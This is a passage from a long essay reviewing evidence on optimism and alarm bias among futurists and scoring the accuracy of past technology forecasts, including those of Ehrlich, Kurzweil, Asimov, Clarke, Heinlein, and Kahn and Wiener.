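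In the original 1998 experiment, distance in time shifted answers by 0.92 standard deviations. If the data follow a bell curve, there is about a 74% chance that a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than one thinking about the near future. In the new experiment, the shift was 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected if distance had no effect. Calderon and colleagues also mention a 2021 replication by Sánchez and others, which found an effect in the predicted direction but much smaller than the original.

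Calderon and colleagues did not repeat the study of pros and cons, so its finding may still be right. People may list more advantages for distant actions for some other reason. But the main reason for expecting them to do so is now weak, and it can't support much of the case that futurists are too optimistic.

### Does hearing about a benefit hide a risk?

People tend to judge that beneficial technologies are safe and that risky ones are of little use. Yet in reality risk and benefit often rise together, because society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and her colleagues (2000) proposed that people base both judgements on their overall feeling about a technology. In one experiment, participants linked high benefit with low risk more strongly when they had to answer quickly. In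 another, information designed to change people's overall feeling about something such as nuclear power shifted their judgements of both its risk and its benefit.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people online in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each participant read about only one of four things: high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The researchers wanted to know whether reading about benefits changed people's ratings of risk, and vice versa.

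| What the text emphasised | Average change in the other judgement |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 points |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 points |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 points |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 points |

People who read about high benefits lowered their estimate of the risk, which is the effect critics of enthusiastic futurists have in mind. But the largest change was among people who read about high risks, who then rated the benefits lower. The effect therefore seems to strengthen whatever impression a person starts with, so it would lead enthusiasts to underestimate dangers and alarmed people to underestimate benefits.

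Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor Finucane showed that feelings cause the effect, since participants might instead have reasoned that a useful technology is probably safe. Their participants were members of the public reading a few sentences, not forecasters. Given Finucane's findings on time pressure, an analyst who spends six months on a report may be less prone to the effect, but neither experiment tested that.

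### What people infer from the disasters they remember

Experience of small disasters can make people complacent about large ones. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006), who writes about the dangers of AI, cites 1962 research on people who lived and worked on flood plains. They treated the worst recent flood they had experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Later research found that dams and levees made floods rarer but led people to take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose as a result. Yudkowsky infers that people probably underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody has ever seen one. This evidence comes from people on flood plains, and futurists may be less likely to make the same mistake because they spend their careers imagining unprecedented events.

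Professional forecasters have made another error he describes. At an international congress on forecasting, psychologists asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The added detail made the story more convincing, so the second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can never be likelier than one of them alone.

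Detail can make a disaster seem too likely, but it can do the same for a reassuring story, such as one in which a United Nations commission develops a dangerous technology first and keeps it safe. Whether this biases forecasters towards hope or alarm depends on which stories they tell in detail. A related error leans more clearly towards hope. People overestimate the chance that a series of things will all go right, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. If a new technology needs seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is about 48%. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one disaster is about 52%.

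### Belief in progress

A deeper source of hope may be the belief that technology has always made life better. Verdoux (2009) argued in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that most transhumanists treat progress as a "central dogma" without examining the evidence for it. They notice the problems a technology solves more than the ones it causes, usually without realizing it. For example, advocates of the petrol car argued that it would reduce pollution by clearing horse manure from city streets. A historian who counts the end of the manure but not the exhaust fumes will conclude that technology keeps improving life.

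Verdoux applied the same reasoning to the future. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of accelerating progress, discussed using microscopic robots to police others that might consume the biosphere. Verdoux expected transhumanists to celebrate such a defence as a great advance, although it would only restore the safety people had before anyone built the dangerous robots. He based this criticism on selected texts and did not count how often transhumanists make the error. Verdoux himself favoured transhumanism because he thought the alternatives were even more dangerous, so someone can want the technology without believing in progress.

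Such a belief may be harder to give up once it is part of a person's identity. In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky described growing up among people who regarded technology as good and its opponents as foolish. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, written partly in reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In the same series, he wrote that as a young man he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good.

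The physicist Nielsen (2024) gives a similar account in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then began to fear that it might lead to catastrophe. The conflict was painful because science was "a core part of my identity", but he still faced it, and thought about changing careers or becoming an activist against AI. Both accounts come from people who changed their minds, so we can't tell from them how many others never considered the danger. People who have built a career on warnings may find it just as hard to admit that a danger has passed.

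### Can anyone foresee the solutions?

Even careful forecasters might lean towards alarm, according to the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can foresee many dangers from what they already know, for example by extending trends in population or metal use. They cannot foresee the discoveries that will remove those dangers, because anyone who could describe such a discovery in full would already have made it. A forecaster who sticks to present knowledge will therefore list problems without their solutions. Deutsch recalled an argument from the 1970s that colour television could not last, because its picture tubes needed the rare element europium to produce red. That argument depended on televisions always having such tubes, which manufacturers have since abandoned.

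Verdoux's forecast is open to this objection. He reasoned that if risky technologies advance exponentially, the gravest risks will grow exponentially too. He acknowledged that defences would probably improve faster as well, but he could describe the dangers in more detail than the defences.

However, unforeseeable discoveries also create dangers that nobody can predict. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out the hydrogen bomb as well as antibiotics. Verdoux mentions leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, whose harms appeared only after people had adopted them. Nielsen points out that someone who knew no nuclear physics would think it impossible for two inert lumps of metal to destroy a city when brought together. Even Admiral Leahy, a senior American officer who knew explosives well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

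Deutsch's argument is therefore strongest when a forecaster discusses one danger that people already understand, such as a shortage of a particular metal. It is much weaker for the total harm that technology will do over a century, because a list of known dangers omits future dangers as well as future solutions. Deutsch accepted that new problems will keep arising and thought that people can solve them with enough knowledge, but nothing guarantees that they will do so in time.

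### Do forecasters forget that people react?

A forecaster who overlooks no discovery can also be too gloomy by assuming that people will do nothing. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 blog post, calls the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster "sleepwalk bias". Its examples include Marx's forecast that the ruling classes would fail to avert revolution, and fears that computers would break down at the start of 2000.

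Forecasters can overstate a danger by leaving out how people will respond to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance of disaster if nobody acts, and a 75% chance that people will act in time and prevent it. The probability of disaster is then 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%, so a forecaster who says 60% makes it look four times as likely as it is.

The post suggests two causes of bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. This confusion can be useful to someone who wants action. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming than a warning, which is easy to ignore because people expect somebody to deal with a serious danger.

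Readers replied with disasters that people did fail to avert, including the First World War, the shortage of lifeboats on the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. The author answered that people do sometimes fail in this way, but less often than forecasters expect. Neither list of examples can show whether that is true. One reader suggested gathering a representative sample of warnings and checking what became of them, but thought this would be hard.

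The author later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk if a disaster arrives quickly, its signs are hard to see, voters have more immediate worries, countries are in conflict or leave the work to one another, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. Several of these conditions could apply to an engineered epidemic, but few applied to the year 2000 problem, which had a known date. So although people usually cope with slow, visible problems, forecasters should be careful about expecting them to cope with fast, hidden ones.

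Confidence that others will act can also be self-defeating. In the example above, suppose people hear that the risk is only 15% and relax. If the chance of a successful response then falls from 75% to 25%, the chance of disaster rises to 45%. Gordon and Helmer knew, and Nielsen also notes, that warnings can defeat themselves too, by prompting people to prevent the disaster. Some warnings that look foolish afterwards may therefore have been correct.

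### Ehrlich's famines and his bet with Simon

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the usual example of a forecaster who was too alarmed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people that decade, not hundreds of millions.

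Ehrlich was Deutsch's example of the error Deutsch described, but Ehrlich could have made a better forecast without foreseeing an unknown invention. Plant breeders, among them the American Norman Borlaug, had developed wheat with much higher yields, and Indian farmers were already planting it before Ehrlich's book appeared. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich underestimated how quickly an existing invention would spread, whereas Tichy found that technology experts expected inventions to spread too easily.

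Sleepwalk bias only partly fits Ehrlich's forecast. He had considered that governments might act, but he thought it was too late for action to prevent the famines. The work that raised the harvests was well under way before he gave his warning, which weakens any defence that the warning helped to avert them. In 2009, he and his wife Anne, who had helped to write the book, still thought it had usefully alerted people to the problem of population, and they suggested that its most serious flaw was too much optimism. He continued to warn of other dangers, and told The Optimist Daily (2012) that climate disruption was a severe threat.

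His career also shows how alarm can win attention. The Ehrlichs had wanted to call the book *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but the publisher preferred something more striking. The book sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television. But we can't conclude from one famous book that alarm usually sells better than hope, because people have forgotten the alarming books that failed.

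There is better evidence that news coverage can distort people's sense of danger. Yudkowsky describes research in which people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study of two newspapers found that such errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting of deaths (0.85 and 0.89). But this research was about how readers judge familiar causes of death, and it did not test whether futurists exaggerate distant dangers to get into the newspapers. Journalists also give plenty of space to exciting inventions.

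The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich had misunderstood scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. In 1980, Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $1,000 worth of metal, split equally among the five. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the real prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

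The bet was a fair test of a prediction, on terms both men had accepted in advance, which is rare in disputes about the future. Yet the price of five metals over ten years is a poor measure of whether humanity is running out of resources. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski compared prices over the last century or so and found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods. Metal prices also had little to do with his original forecast of famine. In the 1990s, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on trends such as global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, not on the state of the environment.

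People who know that the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come may find his error much more obvious than it was in 1968. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew just what the city had known, 24% thought the flood likely enough to require precautions, compared with 57% of those who also knew that it had happened. Telling people to ignore the outcome made no difference.

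### Optimistic and pessimistic ideologues

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected better evidence than Simon's victory on whether optimists forecast better than pessimists. Over about two decades, he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that whether experts were optimists or pessimists made almost no difference to their accuracy. Their way of thinking mattered more. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds.

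Tetlock's ideologues included people who thought the world was running out of everything and people who thought human ingenuity could find a cheap substitute for anything. Both groups forced events into their theories, were very confident, and were slow to admit they had been wrong. La Fontaine (2014) reports in *The Means to Reach Further* that events Tetlock's experts called absolutely certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time.

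Public attention may make this worse. Tetlock told The Optimist Daily that confident experts tend to become the bestselling authors and media pundits, while better forecasters qualify their sentences so heavily that they bore people. If he is right, audiences reward confidence whether it is hopeful or alarmed, and the best-known futurists would be too hopeful or too alarmed. Readers might then think the whole field is biased towards whichever side they had heard more from.

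Tetlock's experts mostly forecast political and economic events a few years ahead, so the result may not hold for forecasts of technology over forty years. But it is evidence against assuming that forecasters are bad because they are hopeful or alarmed.

### Does the evidence favour one direction?

There is more direct evidence of excessive hope than of excessive alarm. Tichy, like Ecken and colleagues, studied participants in real foresight exercises, and the research on transport projects examined forecasts that had turned out wrong. The evidence on the effects of distance in time, reading about benefits and living on a flood plain comes from research on people outside such exercises. Deutsch's argument and sleepwalk bias rest on reasoning and chosen examples.

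This imbalance partly reflects what researchers found easy to study. Organisers of Delphi surveys keep every answer, so anyone can look for wishful thinking in them, but nobody keeps a similar archive of warnings. People who run foresight exercises have also done little to test themselves for bias. La Fontaine, who was training as a foresight strategist, complained that the field had never seriously engaged with the science of how people think about the future.

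Experts who are close to a technology, especially those in business, tend to expect more of it than other people do, and people on Delphi panels tend to give low probabilities to developments they dislike. These findings are a reason to distrust a panel of enthusiasts who call their own technology safe, but they don't justify correcting all futurists in the same direction. Researchers have not measured the opposing biases on a common scale, and a futurist who works for a technology firm probably has different biases from one who studies extinction.

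## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Even a forecaster with no bias towards hope or alarm may be wrong most of the time. Several people have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. Their results range from 3% to nearly half for well-known futurists, and from 7% to 86% for Ray Kurzweil alone. The scorers agree fairly well about what happened, but not about what should count as a correct forecast.

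### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Some people argue that past futurists predicted so badly that nobody should take claims about the distant future seriously. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tried to find out whether their predictions were that bad. He had a stake in the answer, because he was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to score predictions by three mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three also wrote non-fiction about the future, and none became famous because his predictions were accurate.

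Arb's team gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and picked out every prediction they could find that related to technology. They graded each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so the team generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with horizons of at least thirty years, and its percentages leave out the ambiguous cases.

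| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein contradicted himself about the common cold, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

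Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and their overall record "fine". Leech (2022) was slightly less positive in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the report on Arb's work, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Neither had a benchmark. A score of 45% would be poor on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gets half right, but these writers also had to come up with the predictions themselves, such as that people would read documents on a phone.

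### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Dan Luu, a programmer who had worked at Google, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and graded those whose predictions were old and specific enough to check. Kurzweil scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). None of the few predictions Luu could check from Buckminster Fuller, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill were right. Most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to score.

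Luu graded each prediction as written, so a near miss counted as a miss. He left out statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them wrong. But he gave credit for predictions that were right for the wrong reason. For example, Dixon correctly said that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new machines.

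Luu blamed the low scores on futurists' habit of applying one big idea to everything while knowing little about the subjects involved. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years and thought this would make him more reliable than other futurists. He still expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 because he was confident that technologies based on quantum effects would replace them. Asking experts evidently isn't enough if the forecaster then fits their answers to a favourite theory. But Luu's sample is only eight people, and they became well known partly by making bold claims.

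### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Professionals backed by a research institute did about as well as the novelists. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% met this standard. The experts gave the highest grades to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

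The more serious problem was overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser rejected the charitable reading that they meant only that most of the hundred innovations had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and describes them as even bets "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of the hundred to arrive, but about 45 did.

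Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but says they still had something useful to offer. A government that treated each item on the list as roughly an even bet would have had good reason to think about cheap worldwide communication thirty years ahead, though it would have wasted money on half the list if it had treated every item as nearly certain.

### Is Kurzweil right 86% of the time or 7%?

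The figure of 86% comes from Kurzweil's own count. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, repeated it in an article, writing that 115 of 147 predictions had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Diamandis linked to a list on Wikipedia as evidence. Luu graded that list and found 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 with some doubtful cases included.

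Two other groups of graders gave ratings in between. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A second group of volunteers, who signed up through the website Youtopia, judged Kurzweil's predictions separately and more harshly.

| Who graded | Which predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
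|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his choosing | Correct, or a year or two out | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions about 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, mostly about 2019 | True as written | 7% |

These graders did not all score the same predictions. Kurzweil had published his count by early 2013, too early to check forecasts for 2019, which make up more than half of Luu's list. Wikipedia's editors had also left out some of Kurzweil's successes, including his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and some of his failures, including his 1999 forecast that life expectancy would exceed a hundred by 2019.

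Even with an agreed text, graders must decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil scores 50% if the sentence counts as two predictions and 0% if it counts as one. When graders count the parts separately, a forecaster can raise his score by adding safe predictions to risky ones.

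Combined predictions can also make Kurzweil's record look worse. He forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms, two ways of getting computers to find their own solutions to problems, would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because both parts had to be true, so Kurzweil got no credit for the part about neural networks, which was right and would have been worth knowing. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that most people would have dismissed the neural network prediction in 1999.

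Vague wording causes another kind of disagreement. Kurzweil said that cables between the parts of a computer would be "disappearing" by 2009. One person rated the whole prediction partially true, but a commenter on the forum post *Kurzweil's predictions* went through five components and found him clearly right about microphones, clearly wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticized his forecast that computers would disappear as separate objects by 2010 as similarly vague. The forecast was false if taken literally, and if taken loosely it meant only that devices would become smaller and more popular, which few people doubted.

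In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that life expectancy would have no limit. He based this on gains of nearly half a year per year, but Luu gives the actual US figure at the time as 0.2 years. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The predicted date had slipped by eighteen years in fifteen years, so it would be odd to call the forecast nearly right.

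Other predictions look better with time. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 computers would make pictures and music and users would grow attached to chatbots. People have become used to both since Luu graded the list in 2022. Whether it matters that a forecast was too early depends on who uses it. An investor who buys ten years too soon may go bankrupt, but someone preparing for a danger may be glad of the extra ten years, if the danger does eventually come.

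Luu replies that Kurzweil doesn't deserve credit for boldness, because his correct predictions were the cautious ones, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people. None of the correct predictions on Luu's list depended on Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress, so they give little reason to trust it.

### Why do Luu and Karnofsky disagree?

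Luu accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. For example, in a later project, Armstrong's volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and Karnofsky, by Luu's account, took 12% of the predictions to be true. But 12% is the share of all grades that were "true". When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only three of the 105, about 3%, came out as true. The two methods can give different results. If ten people grade ten predictions, and each prediction gets one "true" and nine "false" grades, then 10% of the grades are "true" even though the graders as a group rejected every prediction.

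Luu also objected to leaving near misses out of Arb's scores. If every case that Arb called ambiguous or a near miss counts as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. These scores are well above the 3 to 10% that Luu gave his futurists, and he accepted that the novelists would still do much better.

Part of the remaining gap arises because Arb had a looser standard than Luu for what counts as a prediction. Arb gave the grade "unambiguously right" to a passage that only asked whether computers might make sport less interesting, and to a remark that the effects of pollution would become more apparent with time. Luu would not have graded either one. The novelists may also have made less extravagant claims than Kurzweil, which would have been easier to get right.

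Nobody has worked out how to compare forecasts that differ in difficulty. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of large collections of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, and concluded that he could learn little from them. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Almost nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, which would have shown how hard the questions were. Organisers of even the most prominent forecasting exercises had apparently never gone back to check the forecasts, so participants had little reason to strive for accuracy.

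Many of the old forecasts are also too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Precise forecasts are hard to grade for a different reason, which is that they can be wrong but still useful. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was strictly wrong, but it would have been close enough for planning food supplies.

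Language models may make scoring forecasts much cheaper. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer describes a trial at the forecasting organisation Sage in which he had two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, extract and grade the predictions in a single article by Asimov. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions on different runs, and o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run, o1 found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's human readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as they had.

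That agreement does not show that Arb's grades were right. The models' grades were generally harsher, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's. A model can apply Luu's or Karnofsky's rules to thousands of documents, but somebody still has to choose the rules and the people to score. When Sage asked whose forecasts about AI it should examine, a commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* admitted being tempted to name the AI critic Gary Marcus only because they disagreed with him.

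Karnofsky also argues that present-day forecasters should do better than Asimov because they try harder. The novelists were mostly guessing, while some recent AI forecasts rest on surveys of hundreds of researchers and thousands of hours of analysis. Luu doubts that this helps if the analysis depends on a guess. He points to a model Karnofsky cites, which estimates the chance of AI that transforms society by 2100. The model gives 34% if computing stops getting cheaper and 88% if it becomes free. Nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips had supplied the assumption about cost. Rapid progress in AI since 2022 makes early dates look more plausible, but it doesn't resolve Luu's objection that a long calculation can hide how uncertain its main assumption is.

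### How quickly does accuracy fall with time?

Kurzweil's 1999 book allows a rough comparison of ten-year and twenty-year forecasts, since it makes predictions about both 2009 and 2019. Armstrong's volunteers judged about as many of the 2009 predictions true as false, but they judged almost three times as many of the 2019 predictions false as true. Part of the decline may be due to bolder claims about 2019 rather than the longer interval.

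Tetlock's work on political and economic forecasts is more rigorous. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict such events ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that his experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years. Many people have concluded from this that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser reexamined the results and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock's experts had answered questions about periods of up to 25 years, but hardly any of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due when he published in 2005. His "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years.

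The Open Philanthropy version of Muehlhauser's article also gives results from Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at judging which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but forecasts made a year ahead are a weak basis for estimating accuracy thirty years ahead.

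The dates for the 10- and 25-year forecasts have since passed. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. In a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say the study undercuts two common generalisations about political forecasting: that specialists are hardly more accurate than well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls with time.

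This is the best evidence against the strong form of the futility claim, because it concerns a real danger, covers up to 25 years and uses forecasts that experts recorded in advance as probabilities. But it supports only a modest conclusion, because when change is rare, anyone who predicts little of it will look accurate. Beating generalists is also easier than beating a simple rule that nothing will change, and individual participants failed to beat that rule in the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues described. Finally, nuclear weapons were already over forty years old in 1988, so nobody had to foresee a new technology.

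How fast accuracy falls therefore depends on the subject. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener thought that planners could look much further ahead on matters such as pollution or demand for recreation, which depend on the sum of many people's behaviour, than on international crises, which depend on particular sequences of events. Similarly, Luu says that someone in 1980 could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, but that nobody could have predicted the series of coincidences that began the Arab Spring of 2011.

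### What did the better forecasters do?

Since nobody on Wikipedia's list did well, Luu looked elsewhere for better forecasters to compare them with. He chose them from memory, which he admits could have biased the comparison. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and later Google, made nine predictions about software in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 under the strict rules, and 7 or 8 under the looser rules that futurists often apply to themselves. Yegge thought people were too generous to him.

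Luu was most impressed by internal memos that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. The executives gave few dates, so Luu could not score their predictions, but they predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system. They also described how Microsoft might fail to control it, and Microsoft did fail in those ways. So people who know a technology well can sometimes predict both its uses and the harm it will do to them, though they may not be able to prevent the harm.

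The economist Bryan Caplan did even better, winning all 23 of his public bets that had come due. He mostly waited for someone to say something extreme and then bet against it. Luu points out that this method can never predict a large change until it is already very likely. The method is particularly unsuitable for unprecedented dangers, because someone who always bets against catastrophe will have a perfect record until one happens.

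Apart from Caplan, whose reasoning Luu did not examine, the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and took their own mistakes seriously. Gates, for example, read and annotated every page of a long technical specification within a day of receiving it, and Microsoft's leaders criticised themselves for failing to predict why some of their products would flop. The futurists tended to count their successes and forget the rest. Luu thought this agreed with Tetlock's findings, although Tetlock's best forecasters had to study subjects that were new to them.

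Tichy's surveys seem to suggest the opposite, since the participants who rated their own expertise highest were also the most optimistic. Both findings could be right if experts know more but also want their own field to succeed. Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that Apple's iPhone would win a significant share of the market. He underrated the iPhone even though, according to Luu, his information was as good as his predecessors' had been a decade earlier.

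### Is it easier to predict what is possible than what it will do?

In *Futurism's Track Record*, a short forum post, Muehlhauser wrote that he thought educated elites had almost always massively underestimated what would become technically possible. He thought futurists had done far better, as long as their predictions did not violate known physics, although they often expected things too soon. But neither group could predict a technology's long-term social consequences or tell which workable inventions would sell. He called this an impression from reading old predictions and histories, not a systematic survey.

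Arb's figures allow a rough test of the contrast between predicting what is possible and predicting its consequences. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the first kind, so subtracting one from the other gives the totals for the second. Ambiguous cases are again left out.

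| Author | Right about what technology could do | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three men did better on capabilities than on consequences. The same team graded both kinds of forecast by the same rules, so the difference isn't due to a change of scorer. It may be partly because the capability forecasts were easier. Some of Heinlein's correct ones, for example, said that people would not achieve things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Asimov's 15 predictions about capabilities are also too few for much confidence in his 73%. Still, the figures fit Muehlhauser's impression, and they suggest that forecasts of consequences are less accurate but still have some value.

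His claim that futurists judge feasibility better than elites do has less support. Nobody has scored elite opinion the way Arb scored the novelists. Muehlhauser also had to decide how to treat technologies not yet proved possible or impossible, and he judged them by which way informed opinion was moving. That test favored the early believers in machines as intelligent as people well before anyone had built one. An undated claim that something is possible is also very hard to refute, because its author can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

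A forecaster can get the technology right and its effect wrong, as Dixon did. He predicted that telephone lines would become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't consider that they would reduce the need for extra lines. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave the example of airships. Writers imagined them long before anyone could build one, but almost all of them expected airships to capture cities or sink navies, which airships proved unable to do.

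Forecasters can also foresee a change but leave out its harmful consequences. According to Luu, several futurists on his list predicted that factories and shops would receive goods exactly when they needed them, and praised the system's efficiency. None of them mentioned that it would break down easily, as many industries discovered when the covid pandemic disrupted supplies from 2020. Luu says that almost all of the futurists saw only the benefits of new technology. This directly supports the claim that futurists neglect its dangers, though it rests on one person's reading of a small sample. The claim doesn't fit Toffler well, since his best-known book, *Future Shock*, warned that rapid change was making people ill. Luu also looked informally at well-known pessimists, including Ehrlich, and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

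People who work on risk need to predict both capabilities (whether anyone could build a dangerous technology) and effects (who would use it, how others would respond and how much harm would result). Together, the three novelists were right in 51% of their predictions about capabilities and 35% of those about effects. If a warning depended on one prediction of each kind being right, and the two were independent, it would come true about 18% of the time. An 18% chance of a disaster would still be a very good reason to prepare for it.

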